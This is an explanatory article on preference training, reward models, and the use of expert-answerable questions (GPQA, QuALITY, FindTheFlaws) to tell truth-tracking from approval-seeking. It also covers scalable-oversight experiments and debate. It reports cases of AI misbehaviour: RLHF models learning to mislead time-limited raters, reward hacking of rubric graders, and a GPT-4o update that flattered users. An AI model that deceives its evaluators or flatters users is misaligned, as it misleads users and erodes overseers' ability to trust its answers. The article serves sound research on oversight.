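# Questions that experts can answer and lay raters get wrong, as tests of what preference training teaches

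## What does preference training reward, and why look at questions that raters get wrong?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. When given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with state governors, executive orders and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

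Preference training is a large part of that further training. People, or models standing in for them, compare a model's answers, and an algorithm then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

Preference training directly rewards raters' approval. On most everyday questions, raters approve of true answers, so a model that has learned to seek approval behaves just like one that has learned to answer truthfully. The two behave differently only where raters are wrong, so researchers have turned to questions that experts have settled but other people often get wrong.

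### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert traces the classic recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first train the pretrained model on about ten thousand examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond to questions with answers.

Next, developers collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. They then train a second language model, the reward model, on these results. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, and training pushes the winning answer's score above the losing one's. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a difference in scores into a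 probability of winning. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

In the last step the raters are gone. The model under training, now called the policy, writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Written out, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

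$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. Without some such brake the policy tends to find odd answers that score well and serve nobody.

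The formula does not include whether $y$ is correct. Correctness enters only through the raters' choices, and only weakly. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a comparison is just the better of those offered and is often incorrect. A rater may have to choose between two wrong answers.

### Correctness, human judgement and the reward model's score

An invented example is the question of whether hydrochloric or hydrofluoric acid is stronger in dilute solution in water. Chemists answer hydrochloric, because nearly all of its molecules split off a hydrogen ion in water, while most molecules of hydrofluoric acid stay whole. But someone who knows only that hydrofluoric acid eats through glass and has a fearsome reputation may well pick it.

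In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards that an answer to such a question can earn. The oracle reward, $R^*$, represents what the developer wants, which here is correctness, so hydrochloric earns 1 and hydrofluoric earns 0. Determining it usually takes experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the judgment of an individual rater with limited time, who may miss subtle errors and may favor an answer because it is assertive, flattering or long. $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic substitute for that judgment, typically a reward model's score, and is the only one of the three that the policy receives during training.

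In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, each problem came with about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. The raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who count as lay raters here because they had only ten minutes per program. In a pilot study, the raters had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers set $R^{\text{train}}$ to 1 whenever a program passed the two easiest official tests. This crude proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as two raters correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

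A policy may therefore end up giving wrong answers for either of two reasons. Raters may have approved false answers, which the reward model then learned to score highly, or the reward model may have an error of its own that no rater would endorse. Wen and colleagues give the example of an older summarising system, trained on a simple measure of word overlap, whose high-scoring summaries were barely readable. Such a failure is easy to catch because anyone who looks at the output rejects it. They argue that misleading the raters themselves is more harmful but also harder for a policy to learn, since the policy never has access to $R^{\text{human}}$ and must find behaviour that works on raters as well as on the proxy.

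Researchers also dispute what raters' verdicts measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the validity of preference data, say the standard recipe assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the signal when they disagree. They doubt the first two assumptions, especially for value judgements such as whether an answer is harmful. In one test, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The acid question is much less prone to these problems, because raters can understand it in the same way and give the same answer a week later. But they can all be sincere, consistent and wrong, and using more consistent raters would not correct that error.

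### Where truth and approval make different predictions

A quantity, such as a reward model's score or the probability that a policy gives an answer, is truth-tracking if it varies with whether the answer is correct, even where raters misjudge it. It is endorsement-tracking if it varies with whether raters would approve of the answer, even where they are mistaken. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, using the acid question as an example of a hard case and the formula of water as an example of an easy one.

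| | Rater approves | Rater disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer true** | "Water is H₂O." Truth-tracking: high. Endorsement-tracking: high. | "Hydrochloric acid is stronger." Truth-tracking: high. Endorsement-tracking: low. |
| **Answer false** | "Hydrofluoric acid is stronger." Truth-tracking: low. Endorsement-tracking: high. | "Water is CO₂." Truth-tracking: low. Endorsement-tracking: low. |

Both hypotheses make the same prediction for the water question and every question like it, so only the two cells where the rater is mistaken can distinguish them.

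A little algebra shows why more data of the easy kind does not help. Let $T$ be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, let $E$ be 1 if raters approve and 0 if they do not, and suppose that a reward model's score is

$$S = c + aT + bE.$$

The coefficient $a$ measures how much the score depends on truth, and $b$ measures how much it depends on endorsement. On easy questions $T$ and $E$ are always equal, so the score is either $c$ or $c + a + b$. A researcher can therefore measure $a + b$ to any precision but can't separate $a$ from $b$. An answer that is false but endorsed scores $c + b$, and one that is true but rejected scores $c + a$, so subtracting $c$ from each gives $b$ and $a$. Both can be nonzero, because a score can depend on truth and endorsement in any proportion.

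High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is poor evidence that a reward model has learned to judge truth rather than to copy raters. If raters judge 95 of every 100 answers correctly, a model that copies all their verdicts, including the mistakes, will also match the gold labels (the verdicts that count as correct) on 95 of every 100 answers.

Real scores also depend on length, tone and layout, which the equation leaves out. If the answer "hydrofluoric" comes with a longer and more confident explanation, its higher score may have nothing to do with what raters believe about acids. One question therefore proves little, and researchers need many, with answers that match in everything except correctness and approval. They draw these questions from collections such as GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for non-specialists.

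### Scores, answers and internal states

The claim that preference training teaches a model to follow approval can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

The claim may be about the reward model's scores. This version is the easiest to test, because we can give the reward model the acid question with each answer in turn and see which scores higher.

A claim about what preference training teaches may be about what the trained policy says when a user asks. A reward model's preference for "hydrofluoric" doesn't establish that the policy will give that answer. The training prompts may have contained no chemistry. The policy may also have given "hydrochloric" such a high probability that it never produced the other answer during training, which left the algorithm nothing to reinforce. The penalty term also discourages large changes to the policy.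 Even if the reward model gets the chemistry right, the policy can still make the error, because a policy rewarded for agreeing with users on other subjects may also agree with a user who brings up hydrofluoric acid.

The claim may instead be about the policy's internal states, the numbers that the network computes between reading a question and writing an answer. A policy could write "hydrofluoric" while some pattern in those numbers still varied with the correct answer. Researchers look for such a pattern by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers as input. The possibility is worth taking seriously because a model reads a great deal of chemistry during pretraining and could well have learned the right answer before any rater is involved. Lambert has long described post-training, everything that developers do after pretraining, as drawing out abilities that the base model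 already has. He now thinks this description fits light post-training better than the very heavy kind that the leading laboratories practise.

### What developers reward now

This matters only to the extent that developers still reward approval from people or programs that cannot check the answer. Much of current training does not rely on such approval. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can compare the result with a known solution or run the code. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on rewards from such checks, or from grading against a rubric, as a standard stage of post-training.

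A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a language model applies to each answer. Rubrics let experts write the criteria in advance instead of judging answers one by one. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports sizeable gains from training on expert-written rubrics, though its benchmark belongs to Surge AI, a company that sells such data. For the acid question, a chemist would need to write only one line, "states that hydrochloric acid is the stronger", and the lay rater's mistake would no longer affect the reward.

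Laboratories differ in how far they have moved away from the conventional reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it has stopped using one for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy grades answers against rubrics, which requires only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic or model-based checks for verifiable answers and a judge model trained on preference pairs for the rest. To guard against persuasive falsehoods, answers scored by the judge get no reward if they contain invented citations or overconfident claims. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model and adds answers by human experts as examples of style and quality.

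Replacing the human rater with a model does not close the gap between reward and correctness. Rubrics make it possible to reward answers in subjects without automatic checks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method then depends heavily on the quality of the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures one part of the problem by scoring the same answers twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a panel of three stronger models that must all agree. Both scores use the same rubric, so the comparison exposes a weak grader but would miss a mistake in the rubric. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. That may be right for matters of taste, but on the acid question lay raters would share a bias toward the acid that dissolves glass.

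Ordinary people's preferences are also still used in training. The data for the preference stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, include votes from Arena, a public website where anyone can compare answers from two unnamed models on any subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", but does not give their qualifications or the weight of their choices. Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data for the leading models. The question therefore matters most for open-ended answers in specialised subjects, where no program can check the result and no expert has written the criteria, and matters little for a sum or a piece of code with thorough tests.

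Even a modest share of approval in the reward can matter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals try to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o trained with an added signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believed that the button data probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. A small group of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it.

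## How are questions made that experts can answer and lay raters get wrong?

A question can separate truth from approval only if somebody can settle it and the typical rater cannot. Whoever sets the gold label therefore needs an advantage over the raters. This may be years of training, an hour with a text that the raters see for less than a minute, or knowing where the mistake in an argument is because they planted it. The GPQA, QuALITY and FindTheFlaws collections rely on these advantages. Other researchers start from popular misconceptions, where lay raters err because they already believe something false.

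### Questions that take years of training

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, contains 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. David Rein and seven co-workers paid specialists an average of almost $100 an hour to write questions in their own fields that a clever outsider would get wrong even with a search engine.

A second specialist in the same field then tried to answer each question and commented on it. The writer could revise the question, and another specialist tried the new version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it. They could use the web freely, stood to earn large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than half an hour per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the question set, reports that these non-experts scored 34%, against 25% for blind guessing.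 The specialists who checked one another's questions scored 65%.

That 65% looks low for specialists who were meant to confirm the correct answers. When a specialist's answer differs from the writer's, either the question is faulty or the specialist made a mistake, so GPQA's makers read all the specialists' responses to find out which. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist admitted or described a mistake of their own. These cases account for about 9 of the missing 35 percentage points, and adding them to the 65% gives the 74% that often appears beside it. The remaining 26% includes both faulty questions and mistakes that nobody noticed. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the 9 points as questions that the specialists later found flawed, but the specialists had faulted their own answers, not the questions.

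Both percentages cover every question the specialists wrote, before filtering. Most researchers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. A question was included only if two specialists agreed with the writer, or one agreed and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts who tried it also had to get it wrong.

Many questions could meet this last condition by luck. If every question were equally hard for non-experts and they answered 34% correctly, 73% of the questions would still be missed by at least two out of three of them. Choosing the wrong option from four is also not quite the same as approving a wrong answer that comes with an explanation. A researcher who needs to know what lay raters endorse should collect new ratings of the actual answers.

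### Questions that take a full reading

A rater can also lack time. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of reading questions that almost any educated adult can answer after reading the whole text, but that people miss about half of the time when they have to hurry.

QuALITY hired 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), often an old science-fiction story, and wrote ten questions with four options each. Five people then answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and options first, had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and had five more seconds to choose after it disappeared. Another three or five people read the whole passage without a time limit, answered the question, and said whether it had a single best answer. Writers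 earned a bonus for questions that most of the timed readers missed and the untimed readers got right.

The gold label is the majority answer among the unhurried readers and the writer. It differed from the writer's answer on about 4% of questions. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no clear majority answer or were ambiguously worded, and kept 6,737 of 7,620. The HARD subset is the 3,360 of these that most of the hurried readers got wrong. To check the labels, the researchers asked three new people to read the passages and answer 367 of the questions. Their majority answer matched the gold label 93.5% of the time.

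QuALITY has three advantages over GPQA for this purpose. The experimenter can widen or narrow the rater-accuracy gap by changing the time limit, while using the same kind of people in both groups of raters. The experimenter can also put the whole story in a model's prompt, so the model does not depend on what it learned in pretraining. The questions also cost less, at $9.10 each, while GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, or roughly $270 for each question in the set. Wen and colleagues later used QuALITY for an experiment on what RLHF does to a model's explanations.

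The weakness is that the rater's ignorance is artificial. Someone who has skimmed a story for 40 seconds knows they have not read it, while someone who has researched a chemistry question for half an hour may feel they understand it. The two raters could be equally accurate but have very different levels of confidence.

### Solutions written to deceive

In preference training, raters usually see an answer with an explanation, and a good explanation can make a wrong answer look right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the solutions are correct, and others contain errors that experts have marked.

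The science part, GPQA Diamond Plus, adds a correct solution and a deceptive one to each Diamond question, both in numbered steps. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts. Twenty experts, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, then checked the correct solutions and improved the deceptive ones. They were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to look up formulas. Each deceptive solution also had to contain a clear first error, so that other experts could agree on where it went wrong. The experts rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33 unchanged.

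The team changed the answer options for 19 questions, most often because an expert could not build an adequate deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong ones. A multiple-choice question may have three wrong options that are all so hard to defend that nobody would believe them after seeing the reasoning.

Pairs like these are almost suitable for testing a reward model, because the correct and deceptive solutions answer the same question in the same layout, though their length and tone may still differ. The experts tried to write arguments that would fool non-experts, but Recchia and colleagues did not show the GPQA solutions to any lay people, and nobody has measured how often the arguments in this dataset succeed. So the table's cell for false answers that raters approve of contains answers that experts only expect raters to approve of. The researchers also warn that mistakes inserted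 on purpose may differ from those a deceptive model would make.

### How reliable the gold labels are

Recchia and colleagues set aside seven of the 198 Diamond questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their own experts disagreed with the question writers' answers, leaving 191. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original checkers had already expressed doubt.

GPQA also expects some mistakes in Diamond. It estimates that 74% to 100% of the questions are sound, probably near the top of that range, because a faulty question gets in only if a specialist reaches the writer's answer for a wrong reason. Some faults are harmless. One question on quantum computing attributes a set of operators to a state when they belong to a process acting on states, and has a wrong coefficient, but physicists can still find the intended option by elimination. labindex, a website that compiles benchmark data,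 reports a more pessimistic estimate from the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 10% of the Diamond questions are invalid.

The medical part of FindTheFlaws gives reason for caution about how such sets are made. The team chose its 319 five-option exam questions so that GPT-4 had missed 80% of them according to the official key. Two clinicians then answered every question without seeing the key. They agreed with it only a little more than half the time, and on 97 questions neither clinician chose the key's answer. Those 97 may be hard questions that both clinicians missed, questions where British and American practice differ, or questions where the key is wrong.

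Choosing questions that somebody gets wrong also selects for questions whose gold label is wrong. Suppose 50 questions in 1,000 are mislabeled, and lay raters disagree with the label on 90% of these but on only 30% of the correctly labeled ones. They will disagree on 45 mislabeled questions and 285 correctly labeled ones. Keeping only the disagreements therefore raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to almost 14%. QuALITY has a milder version of the problem. The new readers matched the gold label on 97.0% of the easier questions but on 89.1% of the HARD ones, though some of that difference must be the readers' own mistakes. Diamond reduces the problem by also requiring the specialists to agree.

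How much do a few wrong labels matter? Suppose that a researcher shows a reward model the correct and the deceptive solution to each question and counts how often the deceptive one scores higher. Let $f$ be the true share, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions where the labels are the wrong way round. The measured share is then

$$m = f(1-\varepsilon) + (1-f)\varepsilon = f + \varepsilon(1-2f).$$

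If the reward model always prefers the true solution, $f$ is zero and $m$ equals $\varepsilon$. With seven reversed labels in 198, it would appear to prefer the false solution 3.5% of the time, which a researcher might mistake for a slight bias towards approval. A real effect of 2% would appear as 5.4%, mostly because of label errors. Large effects are distorted much less. If two reward models differ by 10 points, the same errors shrink the difference to 9.3 points, because every difference in $f$ is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. It is therefore better to compare a model before and after preference training on the same questions than to interpret a single small percentage, and to repeat the analysis without the doubtful questions.

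Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance also affects its scores. When Epoch AI ran eight leading models on it, most of them from 2025, the standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points. With errors that large, a 3-point difference between two separate scores could easily be noise, even if every label were right.

### Questions that models now answer better than experts

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the set came out. The leading models now score well above the specialists, who averaged 81.3% on Diamond, according to labindex. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, which reports independent tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%. The page gives the experts' accuracy as 65%, but that figure is for the unfiltered questions.

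Evaluators are losing interest in the set for this reason. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page because it no longer runs the questions on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in its current overall index, and GPQA is no longer one of them. The 1-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash amounts to two questions, fewer than the seven that experts dispute.

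At this level, it is unclear what a higher score means. If 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid, that is 10 to 20 questions, and a model that misses only about seven must be matching the answer key on some of them. GPQA anticipated this problem. It argued that beyond a certain score, a model improves mainly by getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Such a model is giving the answers that the writers would endorse.

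High scores make it easier to distinguish truth-tracking from endorsement-tracking. When a model that scores 39%, as GPT-4 did, picks the answer that lay people favour, the most likely explanation is ignorance. That explanation is much less likely for a model that answers 96% correctly. If preference training makes such a model give the lay answer, or if a reward model built on it scores the deceptive solution higher, the researcher can identify specific knowledge that the model had and did not use.

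The argument applies only to the model under test. A reward model that scores a solution in one pass may be less able to identify the right answer than a policy that reasons at length first, so a researcher should first check that the same network can pick out the right answer when prompted directly. The questions have been public since 2023, so a model's pretraining data may include some of them with their answers. The model might then reproduce the correct answer without being able to work through the chemistry behind it.

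### Lay people with a model's help

Raters can get help from a model by asking it questions or reading its criticism of an answer. If this makes them as accurate as experts, the answers they approve on these questions no longer differ from the true ones. Much of the evidence on whether such help works comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

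A common design in that field is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between lay people's and experts'. The lay people, who stand for humanity facing a system it can't check, try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. At the end, experts judge how well the lay people did, which exposes the mistakes. The newest models are too capable for this design on GPQA, but researchers can use an older one. Mistral Large 2407, for instance, scored 51.3% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs.

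*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at Anthropic. Participants answered four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. The study used gold labels in place of experts.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
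|---|---|---|
| Lay people alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Lay people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (MMLU, an estimate) or unhurried readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, and closed more than half of the gap to the experts. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group whose unaided score (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) was too high to count as lacking the relevant knowledge or skill. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which raters can't do when the answer is unknown. They were sometimes overconfident too, and the weighted vote on MMLU was right only 81% of the time when it reached its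 maximum confidence of 99%.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the lead researchers of FindTheFlaws, examines the transcripts. On MMLU, participants who reached the right answer exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. The researchers suspect that participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. This strategy can make a person and a model more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person never catches a mistake by the model. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts alone do not prove that participants used this strategy, since people may also ask more about questions they find hard. On QuALITY, where nobody could know the answer beforehand, the researchers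 found no such pattern, so the gains there need another explanation.

Their own experiments kept participants from relying on prior knowledge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the first in full. In it, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban grammar. They gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by always copying the model's direct answer.

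Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong and less inclined to follow it in general. The two effects roughly cancelled out, with no significant overall benefit.

The second experiment was closer to careful professional rating. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing only that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4. The model was right 75% of the time. Final accuracy was 73% for participants with the suggestions and 74% for those without, so neither group did better than it would have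 by accepting the model's answers.

After 20 minutes of research with a search engine, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model, and they took this as support. The suggestions were of little use, perhaps because only 39% of those for the wrong answers would, in experts' judgment, lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

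### One adviser or two

In the experiments on confirmation bias, participants mostly heard one side. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assign. The assigned answer is correct half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried both on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, and used GPT-4o to argue. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such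 as mirror life. They recruited 507 people for five experiments, arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue. In both studies judges chose between two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
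| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Rahman and colleagues' results show why a single adviser does no good on average. When the adviser argued for the right answer, 75% of judges who began with the wrong one ended up right, but only 49% of judges who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive, but more judges began right than wrong, so there were more correct beliefs to lose. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for the feedback in RLHF, where nobody is assigned to argue against the answer being rated. The analogy is imperfect because raters in RLHF usually compare two answers, though both may be wrong in the same way.

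The debate group in the 2026 study happened to start at 41.3%, below chance, so judges who forgot their first answer and tossed a coin would have risen to 50%. With about a hundred judges per experiment, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss, even though the gain from debate is statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues' judges started well above chance and still gained 7 points, so their study is better evidence that debate helps. Lay people did not come near an expert's accuracy in either study, so even with debate, a sizeable gap remains between what is true and what lay raters approve.

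Developers who replace human raters with models cannot count on the same benefit. Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates, without first giving them a false belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy, 65.3%, by letting small groups vote after a debate, with confident members' votes counting more. Before the debate, the same kind of weighted vote was right only 45.8% of the time. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself.

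## What should a reward model learn from raters who guess, and from raters who are misled?

Two groups of lay raters can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. Raters in one group mostly guess because they don't know the answer, while those in the other share a false belief and confidently pick the same wrong answer. As ratings accumulate, the first group's scattered guesses cancel out and the little that the group knows begins to show. More ratings from the second group only add support for the wrong answer. The usual training formula quantifies this difference, at least for questions that raters have judged.

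### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turns the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Now let $y_1$ be right and $y_2$ wrong, and let a share $p$ of raters choose the right one. Write $d$ for the score gap $r_1 - r_2$. Training minimises the reward model's average loss, which for this pair is

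$$L(d) = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln \sigma(-d).$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fitted gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that a rater is right. If 80% of raters choose the right answer, the odds are 4 to 1 and the right answer scores 1.39 higher. If raters split evenly, the two answers get the same score. If only 35% are right, the gap is −0.62 and the wrong answer scores higher.

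Early work on preference training already allowed for guessing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between very short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. This gives $p = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$, and the three gaps become 1.61, 0 and −0.69. The correction widens every nonzero gap without changing its sign. If most raters share a mistake, allowing for random errors therefore makes the reward model favour the wrong answer more strongly.

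### From scores to answers

The policy then trains on these scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two answers, this means that

$$\text{new odds of the right answer} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

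The table uses $\beta = 0.5$ and a policy that starts at even odds.

| Raters who choose the right answer | Fitted score gap | Policy's right answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 35% | −0.62 | 22% |

The policy exaggerates the raters' majority, whether that majority is right or wrong. At $\beta = 1$ it would instead give the right answer exactly as often as raters choose it, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the 22% in the last row would fall to 0.2%. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It aims at the same optimum, so it does not protect against errors that raters share.

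The result depends on the policy's starting accuracy as much as on the raters. A policy that gives the right answer 95% of the time would stay at 95% if raters split evenly, because an even split does not change the odds of the right answer. Pure guessing therefore neither raises nor lowers the policy's accuracy, whereas raters who are right 35% of the time would lower it to 85%.

These percentages describe an ideal end point, which real training may never reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training, the usual family of algorithms for this step. They prove that a wrong score barely matters if the policy hardly ever gives that answer. Some wrong scores help, because scoring a mediocre answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it before finding a better one. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt,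 but the researchers also tested the idea on language models. Measures of reward-model quality that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### How much of a low score is guessing

Non-experts answered 34% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly, which is above the 25% expected from guessing. Preference training usually compares two answers, where guessing is right 50% of the time, so the GPQA score does not mean that $p = 0.34$ or that a reward model trained on these people would learn to prefer wrong answers.

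Suppose that a rater knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.34,$$

so $k = 0.12$. Given one right and one wrong answer, the same rater would choose correctly on $0.12 + 0.88/2 = 56\%$ of pairs. The fitted gap is small, at 0.24, but it favours the truth, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it would move a policy from even odds to 62% correct.

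On this reading, the non-experts' low accuracy comes mostly from guessing, and collecting more ratings would help. If each rater had an independent 56% chance of being right about a pair, the majority of 101 raters would be right about 89% of the time. If each had a 35% chance, the majority would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that nobody finds one wrong option more attractive than another, and we can't confirm that from the 34% alone. Suppose instead that a fifth of the questions fool everyone and that non-experts average 42.5% on the rest, which still gives an overall score of 34%. The same reasoning then gives a pair accuracy of 62% on the rest, so a reward model would learn more from those questions than in the first calculation. But on the questions that fool everyone, it would learn to favour the popular wrong answer.

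An average of 56% can therefore include individual questions that are far below 50%. The Diamond subset probably has a higher proportion of these than the full set, though some of its questions are there only because a few non-experts guessed wrong.

The pattern of wrong answers would show whether raters were guessing or misled. If 100 people answer a four-option question and 34 are right, guessing would put roughly 22 people on each wrong option. A split of 50, 8 and 8 would suggest a shared error. GPQA's three non-experts per question are too few to tell these patterns apart.

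### What happens on new questions

The formula for the gap assumes that many raters have judged the pair and that the reward model can score it independently of every other pair. A new question has no votes, and the network that scores it also scores everything else, so its score depends on what the network learned from other comparisons. Different rules can fit the same votes but score the new question differently.

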